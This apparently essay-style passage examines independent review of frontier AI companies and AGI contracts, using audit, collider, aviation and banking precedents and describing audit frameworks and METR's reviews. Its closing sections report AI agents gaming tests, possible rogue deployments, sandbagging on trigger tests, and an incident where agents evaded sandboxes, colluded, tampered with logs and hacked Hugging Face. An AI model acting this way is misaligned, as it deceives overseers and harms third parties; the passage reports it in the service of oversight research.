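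Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model, and each needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work.

### Physicists review a risk to the whole Earth

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a machine that smashes atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared the collisions could destroy the planet. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the laboratory's director asked four physicists to investigate. One of them, Frank Wilczek, had already called the most feared disaster "not plausible".

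Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collisions might create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. They might tip empty space into a more stable state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light. Or they might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself.

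The reviewers argued from physical theory that none of this would happen. For example, a dangerous strangelet would have to meet four separate conditions, and experts considered each of them unlikely. The reviewers also argued from experience that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface over 5 billion years without destroying the Moon. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10^11 collisions between gold nuclei in ten years.

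Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, thought the reviewers had handled the risk badly. In the first version of their review, they calculated upper limits on the chance of disaster under different assumptions. One limit was about 1 in 10,000 over ten years, and they wrote that it still left "a comfortable margin of error". The true risk could have been far lower, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 6 billion people then alive would have meant 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent objected, the reviewers withdrew the claim and declined to say how much risk would be acceptable.

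Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, adds that, as he understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003. Kent objected that physicists and administrators had decided how much risk everyone else should bear, though he didn't dispute the theoretical arguments, which physicists generally found convincing. He wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before any such experiment, in a debate that included "experts with no stake in the experiments under consideration".

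The same problem came up at the European laboratory CERN, which built the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) concluded that the collisions presented no danger. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the five reviewers relied on a paper about black holes that other scientists hadn't yet seen. One of the five, Michelangelo Mangano, had written that paper with one other scientist, so he was helping to judge his own work.

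This is hard to avoid completely, because most people who understand strangelets are physicists, who tend to want colliders to run. But Kent was also a physicist, and he found the mistake because he was willing to look for one. In AI, many people who know enough to review a frontier developer have worked for one or might like to. A reviewer with no stake in the particular decision may be easier to find than one with no connection to the field.

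### Why one in a billion may really be one in a million

In the collider debate, physicists gave some extremely low estimates of the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, that figure is the risk if their argument is sound. An estimate of the actual risk must also allow for the chance that the argument contains a mistake.

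If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the actual risk is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and there is a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The total is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

This is about one in a million, or a thousand times the experts' figure. With 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to 8,000. Nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a lower estimate from the same argument is hardly more reassuring. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40. Using 10^-40 in the formula instead of one in a billion would reduce the total by only 0.1%.

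A one in a thousand chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists make mistakes even when they know the stakes are high. The designers of a US nuclear test in 1954 predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients.

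The safety case for RHIC also had a flaw. It relied partly on planets and stars having survived cosmic rays for so long. But if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on lucky planets would be alive to consider the question, so our own survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected the calculation and still found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, which supported the reviewers' conclusion, but until then nobody had known that it would hold up.

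The most doubtful number in the example is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what it should be. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total would stay at about one in a billion. A physicist could reasonably reply that a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't make a machine dangerous, and both colliders have since run for years without a disaster. But a reviewer who relies on that reply should give reasons for it, because the total depends so heavily on this number.

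A second argument can help a lot if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total risk in the example then falls to about two in a billion. The paper on black holes at the LHC used this approach, arguing that any black holes would quickly evaporate and that, if they didn't, black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work.

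The calculation is less useful for AI risk as a whole, because many estimates of that risk are already large. Price (2023) observes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Adding one in a million to an estimate of 10% makes no practical difference. The calculation would matter much more if a company claimed that the risk from a particular release was negligible, because a reviewer should then ask how likely the company's argument is to be wrong.

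The collider reviewers also had well-tested theories and evidence from billions of years of natural collisions, such as cosmic rays striking the Moon without destroying it. AI reviewers have no such theories, and no natural record of superintelligence to judge its safety by.

### Boeing's employees check Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety in the United States, lets employees of aircraft makers carry out many of the required checks on its behalf. This is practical because Boeing's engineers know the company's designs better than anyone else, and the FAA would need an enormous staff to repeat their work.

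The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly, and the pilots couldn't recover. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Business Jet Traveler reported that congressional investigators found that Boeing's engineers had made mistaken assumptions about MCAS and about how quickly pilots would respond to problems, and that the company was under pressure to keep up production. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also blames a lack of transparency by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report.

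Delegation makes these failures harder to catch. Boeing still pays the employee who checks a design for the FAA, and a serious objection could delay an aircraft that the employee's managers want to sell. The FAA also depends on the company to tell it which assumptions need checking. If Boeing's staff accept a wrong figure for how fast pilots react and nobody mentions it, an FAA official may never know to question it.

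The MAX was also the twelfth version of a plane that the FAA had already approved, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The FAA amended the existing certificate, which let it concentrate on what had changed. This saves a lot of work, but it makes the review depend heavily on the manufacturer's description of the changes. AI companies also release many models as updates to earlier ones. A reviewer who looks only at the changes that a company considers significant could miss a small change that makes the model much more dangerous.

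Even when employees object, their managers may overrule them. Price describes the night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals could fail in the cold. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but gave in after NASA officials objected angrily. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's own engineers estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

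Delegation does not deserve all the blame for the MAX. The FAA itself missed chances to catch the problems, and its inspectors might have accepted the same assumptions even if they had done every check themselves. Flying had also become extremely safe under a system that relied on manufacturers' staff. Price estimates roughly one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights.

Aviation reached that level partly by learning from crashes. Investigators recover the flight recorders, find the cause and make manufacturers fix it. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, in time to prevent a third. A mistake in releasing an extremely capable AI system might not leave time to find and fix the cause, so delegating the checks would be riskier than in aviation. Delegation at Boeing also had a limit that OpenAI's framework lacks, since the FAA still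 had to certify the MAX before it could carry passengers.

### Examiners who work inside the bank

US regulators place examiners inside the largest banks full time. The Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobbying group, says the very largest banks have hundreds of them, though it describes its evidence as anecdotal. Examiners have a legal right to see a bank's internal records and question its staff. If they find a serious problem, the regulator can impose fines, remove managers or order the bank to fix it.

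In return, examiners must keep most of what they learn confidential, including the rating they give the bank. A bank can therefore show them its weaknesses without frightening its depositors or helping its competitors. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an examiner missed a problem or decided not to press it.

Bank examination is the best-known example of reviewers working inside a company, and Anthropic has compared its own arrangement for outside reviewers to it. Examiners probably learn things on site that they couldn't learn from published accounts. Their ratings differ more from what published figures would predict when they have examined a bank in person, though this doesn't prove that those ratings are more accurate.

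The main worry is that examiners become too friendly with the banks. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a confidential study of its own supervision. The study, which later became public, found that examiners inside banks relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, according to Bloomberg News. It described "excessive deference" to the banks and a reluctance to insist on changes.

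Regulators later planned to move some examiners out of the banks' offices. Keith Noreika, a former bank lawyer who temporarily ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), paused his agency's plan because he wanted to continue effective supervision. Bloomberg News also reported that he rejected the argument that working on site makes regulators serve the industry's interests. He may be right that location isn't the main cause, since an examiner who hopes to work for the bank one day has much the same reason to be lenient when working from another building.

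The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked at several ways this can happen. GAO (2019) uses the term "cultural capture" for regulators who come to share an industry's views, usually because of similar education or experience. This can happen without a bribe or a job offer, and the regulators may sincerely believe they are being fair. Regulators may also be reluctant to upset banks whose fees fund their agency.

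The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, moves the lead examiners of large banks to a different bank every five years. It also has other staff review their findings before the bank gets the final conclusions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank regulator, rotates its lead examiners too, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that it didn't collect information about where departing employees were going to work, which made it harder to decide whose old files needed another look. GAO was judging whether the two agencies had sensible policies. Finding out whether rotation makes examiners tougher would take a different kind of study.

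AI reviewers could be even more prone to cultural capture than bank examiners, because the field is small and many of its members have studied or worked together. They are also in a weaker position if they work for private organisations that a company has chosen to let in, whereas a bank can't turn its examiners away or ignore an order to fix a problem. Five years between rotations would be far too long in AI, where a company may release several generations of models in that time. But rotating reviewers every few months would replace them just as they were starting to understand the company.

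### Which features the cases support

The evidence for some features is much better than for others.

| Feature | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the company assigns and pays reviewers, and a second team repeats some of their work | The randomised trial in Gujarat | Strong for the whole package in that setting, but unknown for each part alone and untested in AI |
| A regulator can act on what reviewers find | The dirtiest plants in Gujarat, which faced the harshest penalties, cut pollution most | Moderate |
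| People with no stake in the decision look for flaws in the safety argument | Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found mistakes in the case for RHIC | Moderate that they can find flaws, but weak on how often they would |
| The company's own staff don't replace an outside check | The 737 MAX | Moderate, since delegation was only one of several causes |
| Reviewers rotate, and other staff check their conclusions | The policies of bank regulators | Weak, because GAO looked at policies and not results |

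Some of these features conflict. Reviewers who spend years inside a company learn more about it but may become too sympathetic, and rotating them reduces both effects. Paying reviewers from a central fund avoids this trade-off, because they can keep their access and build up knowledge without needing to please the company to get paid. That makes it the most promising feature to copy, though no one has run a trial like the one in Gujarat on reviewers of AI companies.

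## What would independent review of an AGI agreement look like?

An independent review of an AGI agreement would examine both the contract and the AI systems it covers. Researchers have published two detailed designs for outside review of AI models and the companies that build them, and most of the advice in these designs also applies to contracts.

### The ASPIRE criteria

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, list six requirements for useful outside scrutiny of the most capable language models. Their initials spell ASPIRE:

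- Access. Reviewers need several versions of the model, as well as information about how the company built it and what effects it has had.
- Searching attitude. Reviewers should look for problems that nobody has listed yet. Standard tests are easy to cheat, as Volkswagen showed when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them.
- Proportionality. Riskier models should get more scrutiny. Nobody knows a model's abilities before testing it, so reviewers have to start from predictions based on earlier models and adjust as they learn more.
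- Independence. The developer must give up some control over who selects and pays the reviewers, what they investigate and how, what access they get, and what happens to their results.
- Resources. Reviewers need enough time, money and computing power. Anderljung and colleagues recommend at least six months of outside scrutiny before the release of a leading model.
- Expertise. No single team knows enough about every risk, and only a few government bodies may have the knowledge to assess some biological threats.

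Breaking independence down into parts is useful because a company could let someone else choose and pay the reviewers and still control them by refusing to show them anything important. Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever grants access can, in practice, veto the review.

The six-month recommendation dates from 2023, soon after GPT-4 went through about six months of testing before its release. If reviewers had started on the day OpenAI first warned about Astra, a six-month review would have delayed the release until February 2027. Reviewers who already knew the company and its earlier models might need much less time, which is a good reason to bring them in long before a release.

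None of ASPIRE's six criteria requires reviewers to have power over the company, so a company could ignore a review that met all six. Anderljung and colleagues want review results to influence decisions about training, release and recall, but their criteria assess the quality of the reviewers' information, and someone else has to act on it.

### How confident can an auditor be?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., January 2026) proposes audits of whole companies. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would compare its practices with outside standards and its own policies.

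Reviewing the whole company matters because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger. A company might pass an audit of its public chatbot while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. It might also protect the chatbot well but store the weights insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. With an AGI agreement, the equivalent mistake would be to test OpenAI's safeguards thoroughly and forget that Microsoft also has the right to use the model.

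Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they might be able to conclude | When it could be ready, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an online connection, and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model can reliably help with new cyberattacks | Already in use |
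| 2, moderate | Months | Test logs, records of decisions, staff, and the model without its safeguards | The company's test results are genuine, and it followed its own release rules | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and decisions | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

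Suppose a company secretly trains a dangerous model. Level 1 auditors would miss it, because they mostly take the company's word for what exists. Level 2 auditors would check many of the company's claims against direct evidence but would probably miss it too, because they assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Level 3 auditors would account for how the company used its computing power and should notice if a large amount were unaccounted for. Level 4 auditors should find even a fairly small hidden training run.

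Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and level 2 audits soon for the leading ones. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 not yet feasible, and their dates for reaching both depended on large investments starting soon. One difficulty is proving that nothing has been missed, because an employee could switch off a safeguard in moments or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Researchers had tested tools that let an auditor examine a model without either side revealing confidential information, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

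OpenAI's November 2026 arrangement with four outside organisations provides some of the access that level 2 requires, such as interviews with engineers. Level 3 also requires that someone other than the company pay the auditors, so a developer that pays its own auditors can't reach it by giving them more access.

The two designs agree on a lot, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because several people, including Markus Anderljung, worked on both. Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain if audits became compulsory. The paper's descriptions of what each level can't detect are easier to trust, because they make audits look less useful.

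### When to start a review, and who should do it

The simplest trigger for a review is an announcement by the company that it has built AGI, but the company can then avoid review by keeping quiet. A threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, is harder to avoid but can go out of date. Some early AI rules counted only the computing power used in the first stage of training, but later stages and the computing power a model uses while working on an answer have since become more important.

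Brundage and colleagues suggest matching how often auditors check something to how fast it changes. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year and again after events such as a training run, a release or a serious incident, and would use software to monitor anything that changes daily. A contract changes only when the parties amend it, so reviewers could read it before the parties sign or amend it. They should also review it again when the company's models get close to meeting the contract's definition of AGI, because a definition that seemed clear when it was written may be hard to apply to a real system.

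The company could appoint the reviewers quickly and would know who is good, but the reviewers would then have a reason to please the company, just as Gujarat's factory auditors had a reason to please the factories they audited. If two companies jointly choose the reviewers of their contract, neither can easily pick a friend, but both may still prefer someone who won't hold up sales.

A government could appoint reviewers without the companies' agreement, but Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. They also worry about giving governments, which already make the rules and run national security, even more power over AI. They propose a government-backed "auditor of auditors" that could inspect audit firms and withdraw their accreditation. They base this on the Public Company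 Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the accounting scandal at Enron.

Insurers could pay for the reviews. They have good reason to want accurate estimates of ordinary risks, because they pay when things go wrong. But an insurer with a $1 billion policy limit loses no more from a disaster that kills millions than from a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. A levy on all developers, paid into a fund that none of them controls, would avoid that problem and keep reviewers from depending on one client.

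Anyone who can dismiss reviewers can put pressure on them. It would help if reviewers served fixed terms and could be dismissed only for misconduct, and only by the body that appointed them.

The reviewers could be technical experts, representatives of the public or both. Experts are better at judging whether a model can do what the contract describes, but the public has a stronger claim to decide whether one company should hold exclusive rights to AGI. In a mixed panel, the public representatives may defer to the experts even on questions of that second kind. It would probably work better for the experts to publish their findings first and the public representatives to then decide which risks and terms are acceptable, although this would take longer.

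### What reviewers may see and decide

Reviewers of an AGI agreement would need the full contract, including any side agreements, and access to the models and staff. Companies already show such documents to outsiders when they want to. Before a merger, for example, a "clean team" may read a rival's confidential papers on condition that its members stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

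Brundage and colleagues think that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. For example, if OpenAI and Microsoft refused to show reviewers their definition of AGI, the reviewers would report that they had no reason to think it was workable. This gives the company a reason to grant access without anyone having to compel it.

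The reviewers' powers could range from giving advice to blocking a release. If they only advise, the company stays fully responsible for its decision and can't use their approval as an excuse. But a company under commercial pressure is most likely to ignore advice when it matters most.

A veto gives reviewers much more power than a temporary delay, but mistakes do more harm. Suppose reviewers wrongly object to 10% of safe releases. If they can veto a release, the public permanently loses one safe system in ten. If they can only impose a 60-day delay, safe releases are held up by an average of six days. The delay also gives a board, a court or a legislature time to look at the evidence. But 60 days won't make a dangerous system safe, so someone must be able to extend the delay if the company hasn't fixed the problem.

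With a contract, the delay could come between signing and the date the terms take effect. Many countries already make companies wait to complete large mergers while competition authorities examine the deal. A waiting period is particularly useful for a contract that transfers model weights, because nobody can reliably get the weights back.

### Publishing the result and hearing appeals

Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary of what the auditors examined, how confident they were and what they concluded. The company could write a summary, but the auditors would have to confirm that it was fair. The report should also list anything the auditors left out and why, including any refusal of access.

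Letting the reviewers write the public summary would be safer than letting the company write it. A company can mislead readers without saying anything false, by putting the good news first and describing a serious problem as an area for improvement. Reviewers might sign such a summary to avoid an argument. If the reviewers wrote it, the company could still ask them to remove real secrets, and an arbitrator could settle disagreements.

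Companies also need protection from flawed reviews. Brundage and colleagues would let them correct factual errors, respond to the draft at set points, put their objections on record, and take disputes to an arbitrator. But if only the company can appeal, reviewers will learn that only harsh findings get them into trouble. A dissenting reviewer or a responsible public official should therefore be able to appeal against a favourable finding.

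Reviewers may also fear a lawsuit. A small audit organisation could go bankrupt defending a report that lowered a large company's share price. Both designs would legally protect people who act in good faith. Brundage and colleagues would make this protection conditional on good professional practice, so careless auditors could still be liable.

### Six questions about the contract

A reviewer with the full text of an AGI deployment agreement could start with these questions:

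1. How do the parties define and measure AGI? The reviewer could give two teams the same system and the same definition, and see whether they reach the same answer. If they don't, the definition will cause trouble. Setting a date doesn't help when the target is vague. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*, Sam Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" at that point.

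2. Who may declare AGI, and does anyone have to? OpenAI alone could make the decision before October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The expert panel would have protected Microsoft from a false declaration, but the published terms gave nobody the power to make OpenAI declare AGI if it preferred not to.

3. Who gains from each answer? The reviewer would calculate what each company would receive if the declaration came now, in two years or never. The same calculation is worth doing for executives and staff who own shares. The more money depends on the answer, the less a reviewer should rely on evidence that either company has selected.

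4. Which safety duties survive the trigger? According to Microsoft's announcement of the October 2025 terms, the limits on computing power applied when Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration. A declaration may therefore have removed those limits just as the technology became more powerful. OpenAI could also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria" that the companies didn't publish. And OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, but a reviewer would need to find out whether it could stop Microsoft from releasing a model that Microsoft already had.

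5. Can the parties change the terms in private? In April 2026 the companies announced a new agreement two months after calling the AGI terms unchanged, as Willison records, and Microsoft (2026) presented it as a source of "flexibility, certainty" and greater predictability. The public found out after the companies had settled everything. Companies need to negotiate prices in confidence, but they could give advance notice of changes to safety terms. OpenAI already owes the attorneys general of California and Delaware 21 days' notice of changes that might weaken their oversight.

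6. Who can enforce the terms? Usually only the parties to a contract can sue if somebody breaks it, and they may both prefer to overlook a breach. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and the two companies carried on working together. A contract can give an outsider, such as a charity, the right to enforce certain terms, but that only helps if the outsider hears about a breach in time.

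A bad answer to one question can make good answers to the others worthless. For example, a precise definition of AGI, neutral judges and strict safety duties would protect nobody if two chief executives could quickly agree to delete them.

### Grading the October 2025 panel

The grades below apply the ASPIRE criteria to the published terms of the October 2025 panel, which was supposed to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI:

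| Criterion | What the companies published | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Nothing about which systems, documents or staff the panel could examine | Not disclosed |
| Searching attitude | The panel would check a claim that OpenAI had already made, by unknown methods | Poor |
| Proportionality | Review depended on a declaration of AGI, however dangerous or harmless the system was | Poor |
| Independence | The word "independent", but nothing about selection, pay or dismissal | Not disclosed |
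| Resources | Nothing about time, budget or computing power | Not disclosed |
| Expertise | The word "expert", but no names or fields | Not disclosed |

The contract may have contained excellent rules on all four points marked "not disclosed", but people outside the companies had no way to know, so they had no good reason to rely on the panel.

The two poor grades are more serious because they follow from the job the companies publicly gave the panel. A confidential clause could have told the members to look for dangers too, but the companies announced no such duty. As described, the panel would have had no reason to examine a system that could attack power grids unless OpenAI first called it AGI.

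These criteria are somewhat unfair to the panel, because OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have wanted it to settle a commercial question, which it might have done well. In commercial arbitration, each side often names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. That makes the panel reasonably neutral between the two sides, but neither side represents the public.

The panel's verdict would also have had automatic consequences, which ASPIRE doesn't ask for. One was an end to OpenAI's revenue payments. Few outside reviewers of AI companies have had that much power, and OpenAI and Microsoft gave it to the panel to decide who would be paid.

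### Turning it into a safety review

A few changes to the October 2025 agreement would have made the panel an independent safety review:

- The panel starts work when a model passes an agreed test of dangerous capabilities, or when either company plans to use a much more capable model internally. It doesn't need to wait for a declaration.
- An outside body appoints seven members for fixed terms. Both companies pay into a fund that covers the costs whatever the panel finds.
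- The panel gives separate answers on whether the system is AGI and whether the evidence of safety is good enough for the proposed use.
- Members get at least the access that a level 2 audit requires, at Microsoft as well as OpenAI.
- A majority can delay internal use, release or transfer to the other company by 60 days. The panel can renew the delay once, after which a public authority decides.
- The panel publishes its own summary, and the companies must give 60 days' public notice before they change its powers.

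The earlier discussion of the AGI clause described two equally capable AGI systems, one that OpenAI can reliably stop and one that sometimes hides what it is doing. Under the October terms, the panel would have had to verify both, with the same consequences. Under the revised terms, it could recognise both as AGI, let OpenAI release the controllable system and delay the other. If OpenAI hadn't found a solution after 120 days, the decision would go to a public authority, which could weigh the remaining risk against the benefits.

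The companies should also make sure that large payments don't depend on the panel's decision, because otherwise both would still have a reason to influence it. They showed this was possible in April 2026, when their agreement gave OpenAI's payments a fixed end date. They could then have kept the panel to review safety, since neither stood to gain much from its view on AGI, but they appear to have dropped it.

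The reviewers' fees would have been small. Even at $5 million a year, each year's fees would be one fifty-thousandth of the $250 billion that OpenAI agreed to spend on Microsoft's cloud services in the same agreement. Delays would cost far more, and are probably the main reason a company would refuse independent review.

This version has weaknesses too. A model might deliberately do badly on the test that starts a review, and a level 2 audit could miss a determined attempt by either company to mislead the panel. So the panel could reasonably delay a release if it found a problem, but finding none would be much weaker evidence of safety.

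### Are there enough independent reviewers?

One practical objection with some merit is that almost everyone qualified to review a frontier developer has worked for one, owns shares in one or hopes to work for one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI around the end of 2025. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. If every developer had asked for the most demanding audits at once, these organisations couldn't have provided them.

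The usual rules on independence would make the shortage worse. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor whose clients pay equal fees would need at least seven of them to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might need a higher limit or clients outside frontier AI, but paying all auditors from a common fund would deal with the problem more directly.

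They would also apply different rules to different jobs. A lead auditor couldn't own shares in the company directly, and other members of the team would have to disclose theirs. Someone who recently left the company could still help with a narrow technical task under a lead auditor who hadn't recently worked there. For example, a former OpenAI engineer could explain how the company's monitoring software works, and the lead auditor would judge whether it was good enough. However, the lead auditor might not notice if the explanation was misleading.

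University researchers have many of the necessary skills, and Brundage and colleagues suggest training them to work on audits part-time. Security firms already employ people who test computer systems by breaking into them. Both groups would need time to learn about frontier models, and some academics depend on AI companies for money or access.

The shortage of independent AI specialists matters less for reviewing contracts. Lawyers and accountants can work out who gains from a declaration of AGI, whether the parties can change the terms in private, and who can sue. Thousands of them have no connection to an AI company. AI specialists are needed to judge the definition of AGI and the safety of the system, but a review of an AGI agreement could begin with a team mostly from outside the field.

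The hardest independent reviewers to find are those who can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. Few people can do this well, and many of them learned how inside the companies. A panel may have to choose between an expert with ties to the company under review and an outsider who could miss the problem. It would usually do better to hire the expert, disclose the ties, and ask a second expert who used to work at a rival company to try to prove the first one wrong.

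## What have outside reviews of AI companies found so far?

Outside teams have tested frontier models since at least 2023, usually shortly before a company released them. In 2026 several companies also began giving reviewers access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. One nonprofit, METR, which studies whether AI systems could act dangerously without human control, did much of this work.

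### Too little time before release

OpenAI has given outside teams early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR's *Featured Research* lists tests of GPT-4 and Claude from March 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. It said testers had received both early versions of its model o3 and the final release candidates.

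In April 2025, METR complained that its tests of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had been more rushed than its tests of the earlier o1, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, so its results were a lower bound on what the models could do. It still found that o3 had manipulated tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

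METR said that testing a model's capabilities before release "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself". A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a model it never releases may never get such a test.

### A sound conclusion with a weak argument

From October 2025, METR also reviewed reports in which Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk. METR read the company's argument, looked at evidence the public couldn't see, and asked whether the conclusion followed. In March 2026, it found the evidence in one such report generally clear (METR, 2026).

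In May, METR (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

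METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. With only Anthropic's evidence, which included a weak survey, METR would probably have disagreed. A review that gave only the conclusion would have hidden this, and Anthropic might have used the same survey to defend a more dangerous model.

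### Four companies open up to METR

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. The companies also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR gave each company a private report and then wrote a public one about all four.

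METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. An agent is an AI system that can work on a task for a long time by itself. METR considered whether the agents had the means to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. It expected the second finding to become much less reassuring within months.

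METR examined companies instead of releases, so it could assess models that nobody outside the companies could buy. But it made large concessions to get the companies to take part. Each company could leave without the public finding out, up until it approved METR's use of its confidential information. If a company had left because METR had found something alarming, readers would only have seen a report with fewer participants.

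METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. It avoided prominent comparisons between the companies, so readers can't tell from the report which of the four was safest. It made some of these choices because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It said later assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

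Less than four months after METR's assessment period ended, a large group of agents at OpenAI did something OpenAI staff had not authorised. OpenAI had taken part in the assessment and received a private report from METR. Either the warning was too general to prevent the incident or OpenAI didn't do enough in response, and readers can't tell which from the public report.

### What happened in the Hugging Face attack

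In July 2026, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, which measures hacking ability. Each agent was supposed to work in its own sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the others. But the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then worked together for days to make the scoring software accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs, as Greenblatt (2026) explained in a summary for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They hacked Hugging Face in the process.

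OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a reviewer who examined only models about to be released would have missed it. OpenAI reconstructed what the agents did and why its safeguards failed, and hired advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to confirm its main findings. It also let METR and Redwood investigate the agents' behaviour.

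### Six days to investigate it

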